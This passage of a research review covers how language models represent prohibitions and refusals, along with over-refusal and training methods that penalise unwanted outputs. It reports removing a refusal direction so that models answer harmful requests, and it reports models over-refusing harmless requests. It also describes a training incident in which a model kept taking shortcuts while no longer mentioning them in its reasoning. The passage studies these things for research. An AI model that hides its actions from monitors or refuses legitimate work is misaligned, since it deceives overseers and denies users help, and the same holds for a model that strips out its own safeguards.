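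The study's evidence that forbidden concepts leak into the text is weaker. The study excluded replies that named the concept, so the absence of explicit mentions is not a finding. The remaining replies scored 0.284 for similarity in meaning to the forbidden concept, against 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention it. But replies to prompts that forbade something unrelated, such as flowers, scored higher, at 0.299. Any prohibition may change how a model writes, and forbidding the white bear produced text slightly less similar to it than forbidding something unrelated did.

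### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a more direct test at Anthropic. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how closely the residual stream on each token of the sentence matched a direction that represents the word.

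Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most models, "don't think about" still left the word slightly more active than a set of unrelated words. The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller, or absent, when the sentence was a statement such as "I don't often think about aquariums" rather than an instruction.

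In Claude 3 models, the word they were told to think about remained active through the final layer, where it could influence the next token. In Opus 4.1, its activation was strong about two-thirds of the way through the network but faded to baseline by the final layer. A concept can therefore be active inside a model and have practically no effect on what it writes.

Unrelated words are not an ideal baseline, because the prompt mentions aquariums but not those words. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models, using the same copying task without any instruction as the baseline. They found that "do not think about" mostly returned the concept to its baseline level, though a weak trace remained in some models.

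This is compatible with Rana's result, in which a forbidden word became quite probable inside the network before the last layers reduced its probability. Copying out a sentence about something else doesn't require a model to represent aquariums, so the instruction has almost nothing to suppress, whereas a question about the capital of France makes "Paris" likely from the start. When the task calls for the forbidden word, the model seems to retrieve it first and, if the prohibition holds, keep it out of the answer in the last few layers.

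## How refusal works inside the network

A refusal is itself text the model has to write, and researchers have found that a fairly simple signal inside the network can trigger it.

### Finding a refusal direction

The usual method compares the model's internal vectors on two sets of requests, harmful ones that it normally refuses and harmless ones that it normally answers. If x(ℓ, q) is the residual stream at layer ℓ just before the reply to request q, the refusal direction at that layer is

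r(ℓ) = average of x(ℓ, q) over harmful requests − average of x(ℓ, q) over harmless requests.

Dividing r by its length gives a vector r̂ of length one. The dot product of x and r̂ then measures how strongly a request activates the direction r̂.

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number reflects how harmful a request is, and the second reflects whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. Two harmful requests give (5, 4) and (3, 2), which average (4, 3). Two harmless ones give (2, 4) and (0, 2), which average (1, 3). The difference r is (3, 0), so the unit vector r̂ is (1, 0). The harmful requests score 5 and 3 on this direction, and the harmless ones score 2 and 0. Adding r to the harmless average turns it into the harmful average.

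The direction depends on which requests the researcher compares. If the harmless set contained only simple questions, with vectors (1, 0) and (1, −2), the difference would be (3, 4) and r̂ would be (0.6, 0.8). This direction would partly measure whether a request asks for instructions, so the harmless request at (2, 4) would score 4.4, higher than the harmful one at (3, 2), which would score 3.4.

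Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by changing only part of each request. For example, they changed a request for a tutorial on picking a lock to one on planning a week's meals. In Qwen3-4B, directions from these matched pairs affected the model's behaviour more than directions from unrelated sets of requests.

The idea of a single refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and selected one direction for each model. When they added the direction, models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, models largely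 stopped refusing harmful requests. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal and not just a sign of it, although other directions could have the same effect.

### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions and found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

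where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. With two such vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. All the models they tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, and larger models in the Qwen2.5 family seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

Two directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism, because changing one early in the network can alter the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that did not affect each other at any layer. They found several and concluded that refusal has several independent mechanisms. They acknowledge that optimising every direction towards the same target replies may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

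Very different directions can also act through the same output. Kazei (2026) studied how small models respond to questions they can't answer in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Three methods of finding a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B gave directions 50 to 81 degrees apart. Each direction could make the reply begin with "As", the usual start of this model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). A model may therefore have fewer refusal mechanisms than refusal directions.

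*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 types of refusal, from refusals of hate speech to replies to incomplete questions. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, which ranged from brief expressions of confusion to professional disclaimers.

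To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many are interpretable. The researchers found that many types of refusal share a core of features, along with others specific to a style or subject.

Two other studies differ on how much refusals for different reasons have in common. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one the model should refuse because it lacks the knowledge, one it should refuse on safety grounds, and an answerable version of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The closest comparison from Itai and colleagues gave only 0.19, although that is still about ten times the typical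 value for two random directions in a space of that size.

Differences in method probably explain part of this gap. Itai and colleagues compared the most effective direction for each reason, and these came from different layers. Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that all six of their models refused, whereas Itai and colleagues chose prompts on which a model should abstain, whether or not it did. The directions Itai and colleagues found may therefore contain less of the refusal itself. Even so, weakening their direction for harm led the model to invent an actress who played a fictional character, so the two kinds of refusal were not separate in that model either.

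Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and specifies its reason later. The directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge diverged mainly in the last layers, where the safety direction favoured words about law and privacy and the other favoured words about uncertainty. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Safety refusals may therefore rely more on what the two kinds have in common.

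### Judging harm and declining

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it might represent harm instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining requests that the model handled wrongly, such as harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal vectors clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

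They then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because "Certainly" is the opposite of how a refusal begins. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the judgement alone, because we would also expect "No" if the direction simply promoted negative words. In a discussion of the authors' summary of the work, a commenter objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The authors accepted that the direction may elicit refusal words directly, without representing a decision to decline.

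The results in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) are compatible with this separation, though they seem to contradict it. In five models, the direction from harmless to harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.86 with the direction from harmful requests the model answered to harmful requests it refused. Both directions were measured at the point where the model's reply is determined. According to Zhao and colleagues, the vectors mostly reflect refusal by then, so both comparisons would capture it.

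A similar division may exist for unanswerable questions. *Abstention geometry*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model has separate representations of whether a question is answerable and whether the model will abstain.

Most of these experiments measured models just before they began a reply, but many current models write out their reasoning first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) argues that such a model could decide to refuse at any point in its reasoning, so the decision is harder to locate. The directions may not change much, though. When Itai and colleagues altered them in Qwen3-4B, the effects at each layer were nearly the same with reasoning on and off.

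### When declining is the default

A harmful request adds a signal that starts a refusal. Anthropic found the opposite arrangement for questions about unfamiliar people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't recognise the name, so it apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person.

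The "can't answer" features that lead to this reply are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent familiar people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin case made the model name an apparently random sport, and weakening them in the Jordan case sometimes made it express uncertainty.

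In this circuit, the model declines by default and must inhibit declining to answer, contrary to the idea that models act unless something holds them back. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. Its known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name, and weakening them enough made the model decline. The false answer therefore seems to have come from too much inhibition of declining rather than too little inhibition of answering.

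Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. Most of the effects needed changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism. But the evidence for the default goes beyond this one case. *Do I Know This Entity?* had already identified features for known and unknown entities, and changing them could make a model decline questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones.

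When the researchers gave the same Claude model an unfinished sentence about Batkin without the conversation format, it guessed pickleball. Its training as an assistant presumably taught it to decline by default in conversations.

Other models seem to have a different default. Kazei asked 784 factual questions of Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 402 wrongly and declined 147, all about things that happened after its training data ended. Kazei found no feature that marked wrong answers in general, and concluded that this model tries to answer by default and declines only when something triggers it, such as a recent date.

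Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 37% for Qwen. Both models answered about 30% of all the questions correctly, so greater knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, while the report on Qwen3 describes no such step. This compares only two models, but it suggests that training can make either answering or declining the default.

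### An action or a brake

Refusing a harmful request is more like performing an action than inhibiting one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found features for specific dangers, such as hidden ways into a computer system, that the model seems to have learned in pretraining. These activate more general "harmful request" features, which probably formed during fine-tuning. The general features then activate refusal features, and the model produces a reply with its own opening and content.

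In Kazei's experiments, pushing Qwen's internal vector towards refusal made nearly every reply to questions the model had got wrong begin like a refusal, but only about 30% went on to decline to answer. Starting the reply with the same opening words, without changing the vector, produced refusals about as often. In this small model, pushing the vector towards refusal seems to do little more than choose the first word, and ordinary text prediction produces the rest of the reply. This is closer to Guthrie's view of extinction than to Pavlov's.

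If refusal is an action, a model that refuses reliably may still be poor at holding back in other ways. It can learn to write an apology when it sees a dangerous request, but there is no particular text it can learn to write to follow the instruction "no bullet points". This difference may also help explain why coding agents left working code alone more often when they could report that the bug was gone, since reporting gave them something to do.

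One objection is that a signal that outcompetes compliance still inhibits it. Son and colleagues found that the direction common to both kinds of refusal raises the logits of words such as "sorry" and lowers those of words such as "sure", so it seems to suppress compliance as well as promote refusal.

At the last step, however, the distinction has no effect, because only the differences between logits matter. The objection is about earlier steps, where the refusal signal could either weaken the network's computation of an answer or leave it intact and outweigh it.

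The evidence slightly favours outweighing. In the Batkin case, sport-related features still pushed the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features had more influence. Kazei pushed Qwen towards refusal on 30 questions that it normally answered correctly. With the strongest push, every reply began like a refusal, yet 53% still gave the correct answer. It is unclear why the other replies did not, because this push was nearly twice the size of the vector it altered and may have disrupted the model in other ways.

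A better test would strengthen the "can't answer" features in the Jordan question and measure the basketball features in later layers. If the basketball features stayed just as active while the model declined, the refusal signal would be outweighing the answer. If they weakened, the signal might be inhibiting the answer. The experiment would need a control in which an equally strong signal made the reply begin with something else, such as a greeting, because any competing reply might weaken the answer. Only a larger drop with the refusal signal than with the control would suggest a mechanism dedicated to inhibition.

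### Refusing too much

Models often refuse harmless requests, which is hard to explain if holding back is always harder than acting. It may instead be hard to make a model refuse only the right requests. Suppose each request has a refusal score, and the model refuses if the score exceeds 1. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. The table shows how often the model would refuse under two changes.

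| Change | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 16 |
| Add 1 to every score | 98 | 50 |
| Move the means 4 apart and refuse above 2 | 98 | 2 |

Adding 1 to every score makes the model refuse more often but doesn't help it distinguish requests it should refuse from harmless ones. Strengthening a refusal direction seems to have much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unaltered models refused half of the requests that called for refusal and half of the harmless ones. Strengthening any of the 11 directions in Gemma made it refuse at least 92% of the first group and at least 93% of the second. One direction had a weaker effect on Llama 3 8B but was no more selective, raising refusals to 65% of the first group and 70% of the second.

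*OPIUM* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect on 318 harmless prompts from a test of excessive refusal. Adding a refusal direction to Qwen2.5-7B reduced the share of prompts it answered fully from 56% to 38%. A method also designed to preserve good answers raised the share to 61%, but lost part of the safety gain.

Training can also make a model too cautious. When Son and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests and then to refuse questions beyond their knowledge, the models refused many unsafe requests but became substantially worse at general tasks and factual questions. Reversing the order preserved those abilities. How much restraint a model learns therefore depends partly on how the developer combines different kinds of refusal training.

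Tests of excessive refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that XSTest contains 250 such prompts, and that its creators found models often reacted to individual words instead of the request's meaning. OR-Bench extended the approach to 80,000 prompts.

Current models do much better on the older tests of excessive refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that these older tests were close to saturated, apparently because models now refuse few of their prompts. This shows that developers can make refusal more selective, at least for familiar cases, but how well the improvement carries over to new cases is unclear because developers may have trained their models on similar prompts.

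*Blind Refusal* (2026) tested how models respond when users ask for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Across 19,430 evaluations, models gave practical help 24.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% in control cases, so they took some account of whether a rule deserved to be obeyed. But they refused 59.6% of the time even when the request carried no separate safety risk.

Some of these refusals may not be mistakes, because a model usually can't check a user's account of a rule, and a developer might reasonably prefer caution. But in the study of legal prompts, presenting a harmless request as coming from a legal authority made models refuse it more often, and such caution can't easily explain that. The prompts may have contained words that the models associated with harmful requests.

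Because models can refuse for the wrong reasons, a high refusal rate is poor evidence of good judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that ranking leading models by refusal rate on 141 biology research prompts is misleading. The benchmark has a separate set of 15 prompts that a model should refuse.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that some false refusals occur even when a model represents the request as harmless. Improving the model's judgement of harm therefore won't necessarily fix the problem. It may also need to learn to connect that judgement better to its reply. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim trained models on reasons for refusing instead of stock refusals. According to Joad and colleagues, this reduced false refusals while preserving safety, perhaps because learning to write a stock apology doesn't teach a model when to use it.

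## Training experiments on reducing a behaviour

Training a model on reasons for refusing gives it something new to write. Many other methods penalise the unwanted output instead. The penalty makes that output less likely and other outputs more likely, and the methods differ most in which other outputs become more likely.

Unlikelihood training, an early example, lowers the probability of unwanted words. Welleck and colleagues used it in 2019 to reduce repetition, where almost any other likely word is an improvement. In 2021, Hosseini and colleagues applied the same loss to negation. The choice of replacement matters more in that task, but the loss shifts probability to whatever the model would otherwise have said next, whether or not it is good.

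### Preference training can lower both replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference training that penalises one reply and rewards another. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. For any reply y, let r(y) be the log-probability that the model now gives it, minus the log-probability that the reference gives it. If y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

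L = −log σ(β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]),

where σ is the same function as in Rana's curve and β is a constant. Because only the gap between the two replies matters, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* points out, the loss can fall while both replies become less likely. Suppose the preferred reply drops from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.05 to 0.001. The preferred reply is now 50 times as likely as the other instead of twice as likely, so the loss has improved. But the two replies have lost almost 0.10 of probability between them, and the loss does not control which other replies gain it.

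Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it by training models on a single prompt that asked for a one-word reaction to a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "No" became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings such as "yes" replaced it.

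A logit is the dot product of the model's final internal vector with the token's output vector, so a change in the internal vector affects every token at once. If training could change each logit separately, a DPO step on one-word replies would raise "No", lower "Never" and leave the other logits unchanged. Instead, DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the output vector of "No" minus that of "Never". Suppose output vectors have only two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. With the values below, the push is (−2, 0) − (−3, 1) = (1, −1).

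| Token | Output vector | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | (2, 0) | +2 |
| "No" | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| "Never" | (−3, 1) | −4 |

Training makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. The two negative words are so similar that making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely.

When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, the models refused less often. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a refusal always counted as better than a reply that complied. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma 2B. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so much of the training pushed the models away from one refusal in favour of another.

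Razin and colleagues found that they could predict which pairs would do damage from the model's internal vectors. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected replies, their score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

Training on high-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the preferred reply, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Adding a term that directly rewarded the preferred reply also raised refusal rates, but by less.

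A developer who wants fewer bullet points might pair each bulleted reply with the same content in paragraphs. The developer would have to check the model's internal vectors to judge whether such pairs are safe to use, because the number of edits separating two replies did not predict displacement in these experiments.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found the squeezing effect in longer replies from real language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the probability of the preferred and rejected replies, rephrasings, and other text. Nearly all of these became less likely during DPO, while the tokens that the model already ranked first became more likely. The total log-probability of the top-ranked token at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger rise than ordinary fine-tuning produced for the preferred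 replies. After the first word on which two replies differ, their contexts also differ, so the penalty on the rejected reply has no matching reward at the same position.

Squeezing is worst when the rejected reply was already unlikely, as replies written by people or other models often are. A penalty works better on something the model actually does, so Ren and Sutherland tried fine-tuning on both the good and the bad replies before starting DPO. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model to the usual one in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of it. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimiser instead, because its analysis traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply.

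Unlikely replies can't be the only cause, because the models in Razin's refusal experiment wrote both replies themselves and still lost much of their tendency to refuse. Similarity between the replies seems to be a separate cause.

### When penalties work well

Zhu and colleagues got good results from penalties alone in mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each, and either rewarded only the correct attempts or penalised only the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once. MATH is a broad set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a much harder set of 30.

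| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Reward correct attempts | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalise wrong attempts | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, which does both | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of full weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without showing the model a correct solution, and they preserved its ability to find a correct answer when given many attempts. Rewards alone made the model repeat a narrower set of solutions. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to only a few problems, so the MATH results are stronger evidence.

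This setting is unusually favourable to penalties. The penalised attempts are the model's own, so they are mostly outputs it might produce again. Before this training, the model already solved 63.2% of the MATH problems in one attempt, so much of the probability taken from wrong solutions could go to right ones. The penalties also stop once the model stops making mistakes. Even so, Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone, and that adding weak rewards avoided the decline.

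Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Penalties alone helped Qwen2.5-Math, though less than combining them with rewards. They harmed a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In Qwen3-8B-Base, they kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model wrote garbled text. Rewards alone also failed in that model at first, because it learned to guess answers without working them out.

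Tang and colleagues then changed the strength of penalties on individual tokens. Stronger penalties made the model's choices more varied when the penalised tokens were likely, and less varied when they were unlikely. This dependence on likelihood is good experimental support for the squeezing calculation.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account than Zhu and colleagues of where penalties send probability. It warns that the most likely alternative gains probability while less common but valid solutions are left with too little. *SPS* reports that GRPO makes a model's attempts less diverse in this way. Which view fits a given case depends largely on whether the most likely alternative is a good one.

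*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO sometimes barely raised the probability of correct solutions and sometimes lowered it. For agents that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives two conditions that make this worse: a wrong attempt to which the model assigned low probability, and a wrong attempt whose internal vectors resemble those of a correct one. Studies of DPO had identified the same two conditions.

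The similarity condition creates a dilemma, because a near miss can be the most informative mistake. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers. One option is to penalise only the part of an answer that went wrong. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) does this for mathematical solutions by sparing the correct opening steps. Its method did better than GRPO on both single and repeated attempts.

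These results don't transfer directly to prohibitions. A model can get a problem wrong in many different ways, and training usually only has to make it choose better among solutions it can already write. A habit such as using bullet points may appear in nearly every attempt, leaving few attempts without it for training to favour.

### Four ways to teach a model "not"

Yoon and colleagues compared four training methods on one task, which was to change the answer when a question contains "not". They trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of original and negated factual questions. Every method also included a term that discouraged changes to the model's answers to the original questions.

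Unlikelihood training penalised the original answer, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give a substitute answer, which the researchers drew at random from the model's answers to other questions of the same type. DPO used that substitute as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), strengthened the change that "not" already caused in the model.

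The table gives results on new questions from the same source. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that belonged to the correct category, such as cities. The next column is the product of the two rates, which gives the share of all answers that changed to something of the right kind. Variety is 100% minus the share taken by the most common answer in each category.

| Method | Changed (%) | Right kind (%) | Changed to the right kind (%) | Variety (%) |
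|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 58.0 | 90.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 73.6 |
| Supervised | 96.8 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 8.0 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 86.5 |

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost eliminated the unwanted answer, but the resulting models gave fewer usable answers than the untrained model. On questions from five other sources, about 52% of each model's answers were usable, compared with 45% for the untrained model, 83% for ALiT and 86% for supervised training.

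DPO's result is more surprising because each of its training pairs included a substitute of the right kind. Likelihood displacement is a plausible explanation, since "Madrid" and "Paris" are similar answers, and training a model not to name one city may make it less likely to name any city. Yoon and colleagues did not track the probability of the substitutes, which would have tested this. They also used only one setting for each method, so a gentler version of DPO might have done better.

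Supervised training had the opposite weakness, with a single answer accounting for about 92% of replies within each category. The random substitutes may be partly responsible. A model can't predict a random choice, so the best it can do is spread its probability over all the candidates. If the software then always picks the most probable answer, it will pick the same one every time, even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the others. When the original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions, supervised training made matters worse, reducing the rate of change from 34.2% to 18.8%.

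### How the adaptive target works

ALiT begins with the logits for the first token of the answer. In the invented example below, adding "not" lowers the logit for "Madrid" by 2 and raises the logit for "Paris" by 2, but "Madrid" still has the highest logit.

| Token | Original question | With "not" | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | 10 | 8 | 5.5 |
| "Barcelona" | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "Paris" | 5 | 7 | 9.5 |

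The method builds the target in four steps:

1. Measure the model's confidence in its original answer as the gap between its two highest logits on the original question. Here the gap is 10 − 6 = 4.
2. Take the change that "not" caused in every logit and multiply it by a number β, starting at 1.
3. Increase β until some other token beats "Madrid" by the gap from step 1. "Paris" leads by (5 + 2β) − (10 − 2β) = 4β − 5, which reaches 4 when β is 2.25.
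4. Convert the resulting logits into probabilities and train the model to match them on the negated question.

In this example, the target lowers "Madrid" from 67% to about 2% and raises "Paris" from 24% to 95%. The correction is larger when the model's habit is stronger. If the model had been more confident, with "Madrid" at 12 on the original question and 10 on the negated one, the required lead would have been 6 and β would have been 3.25. The targets come from a frozen copy of the model, so they do not change during training.

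ALiT doesn't need anyone to supply a substitute, because it finds one from how the model's own logits shift when "not" is added. But if "not" doesn't bring any alternative closer to being the top prediction, ALiT keeps the model's existing logits for the negated prompt as the target and corrects nothing. The same problem could arise with forbidden words, which Yoon and colleagues did not test. In some of the failures in Rana's experiment, the instruction raised the probability of the word it forbade, and strengthening that change would not help.

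One set of figures casts some doubt on the size of ALiT's advantage. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised the rate at which answers changed to 40.2% where the original answer was the model's most common negated answer, and to 67.1% where it was not. The overall rate should fall between these two, but the overall rates they report are higher than both, at 96.6% on the training source and 85.0% elsewhere. The breakdown may come from different questions or another version of the model. ALiT raises the rate either way, but the difference between 67% and 97% is large.

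### Removing a behaviour or routing around it

A training method can make a behaviour rare without removing what produces it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, after using DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, less toxic. A feed-forward layer adds many fixed vectors to the residual stream, each scaled by how strongly the current text activates it. The researchers found that some of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities in the model before DPO.

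DPO more than halved the model's average toxicity score, from 0.453 to 0.208, on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but small adjustments throughout the network shifted the residual stream so that it activated them less. Lee and colleagues could undo the training by reactivating the vectors, and concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability instead of removing it. This matches the view that extinction leaves the original response in place under a new one.

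It is less clear that this is specific to reducing a behaviour. Fine-tuning often changes a network's weights only slightly, so a habit added by brief training might be just as easy to undo. Lee and colleagues did not make that comparison. A fuller test would compare how many examples it takes to restore a suppressed behaviour with how many it takes to teach that behaviour to a model that never had it. It would then do the same in reverse for a behaviour that training had added.

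Penalties can also leave the behaviour unchanged and alter only its visible signs. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the training did not distinguish between the two. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated its success. Google uses the incident to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

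### Scoring that makes holding back a losing choice

A scoring rule can discourage restraint even if it doesn't penalise it, as Kalai and colleagues argue about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model that maximises its score always guesses.

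They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. Answering is then worth 0.6 points at 90% confidence and −0.6 at 60%, so the model does better to abstain in the second case.

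*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) measures how often models abstain from questions they should not answer directly, for example because a necessary fact is missing. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Such training usually rewards a correct final answer, which is a likely cause of the drop, but the study did not vary the reward to check.

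The same reasoning applies to an agent deciding whether to edit a program. Suppose training gives one point for leaving correct code alone or fixing broken code, and nothing otherwise. If the agent believes the bug remains with probability b, and could fix it with probability f, editing earns an expected b × f points and doing nothing earns an expected 1 − b. When every training task contains a bug, b is always 1, so doing nothing never earns a point. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning creates this habit of editing.

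Adding tasks that need no change would alter the incentive, but it could also make agents too passive. In the harder tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues built from incorrect fixes, agents could repair only about a quarter of the bugs even when they started from the original code. With f at 0.25, editing has the higher expected score only if the agent is more than 80% sure that a bug remains. An agent that was 70% sure would score higher on average by leaving the code alone. Giving half a point instead of a whole one for correct inaction would lower the threshold to about 67%. The right credit for inaction depends on how much harm a needless edit does compared with a missed repair.

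### Choices for developers

The case for supplying a replacement is fairly strong, provided that training rewards the replacement directly. Supervised training on substitutes kept Gemma's answers in the right category, while DPO, which only compared the substitute with the original, did not. Razin and colleagues' supervised term also protected refusals. The replacements should vary in a way the model can learn, since random ones may have encouraged Gemma to converge on a single replacement. For a ban on bullet points, the training examples could include good paragraphs, short sections and tables, each used where it suits the content.

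Rewarding correct inaction has weaker support. The arithmetic is sound, and agents left working code alone more often when a prompt gave them a way to report that no change was needed. But those experiments did not change the reward. A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same programming tasks, also train one of them on tasks where the reported bug had already been fixed, and compare both copies on new tasks of each kind.

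Training a model on matched pairs of tasks, one where it should act and one where it should hold back, should help it learn the difference. When Jang and colleagues trained models only on reversed instructions, the models got worse at following the originals. Yoon and colleagues trained on both versions of each question, and accuracy on the originals stayed within a point of its starting value under all four methods. The two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. These pairs also differ from the pairs of similar replies that caused displacement, because each task has its own correct response.

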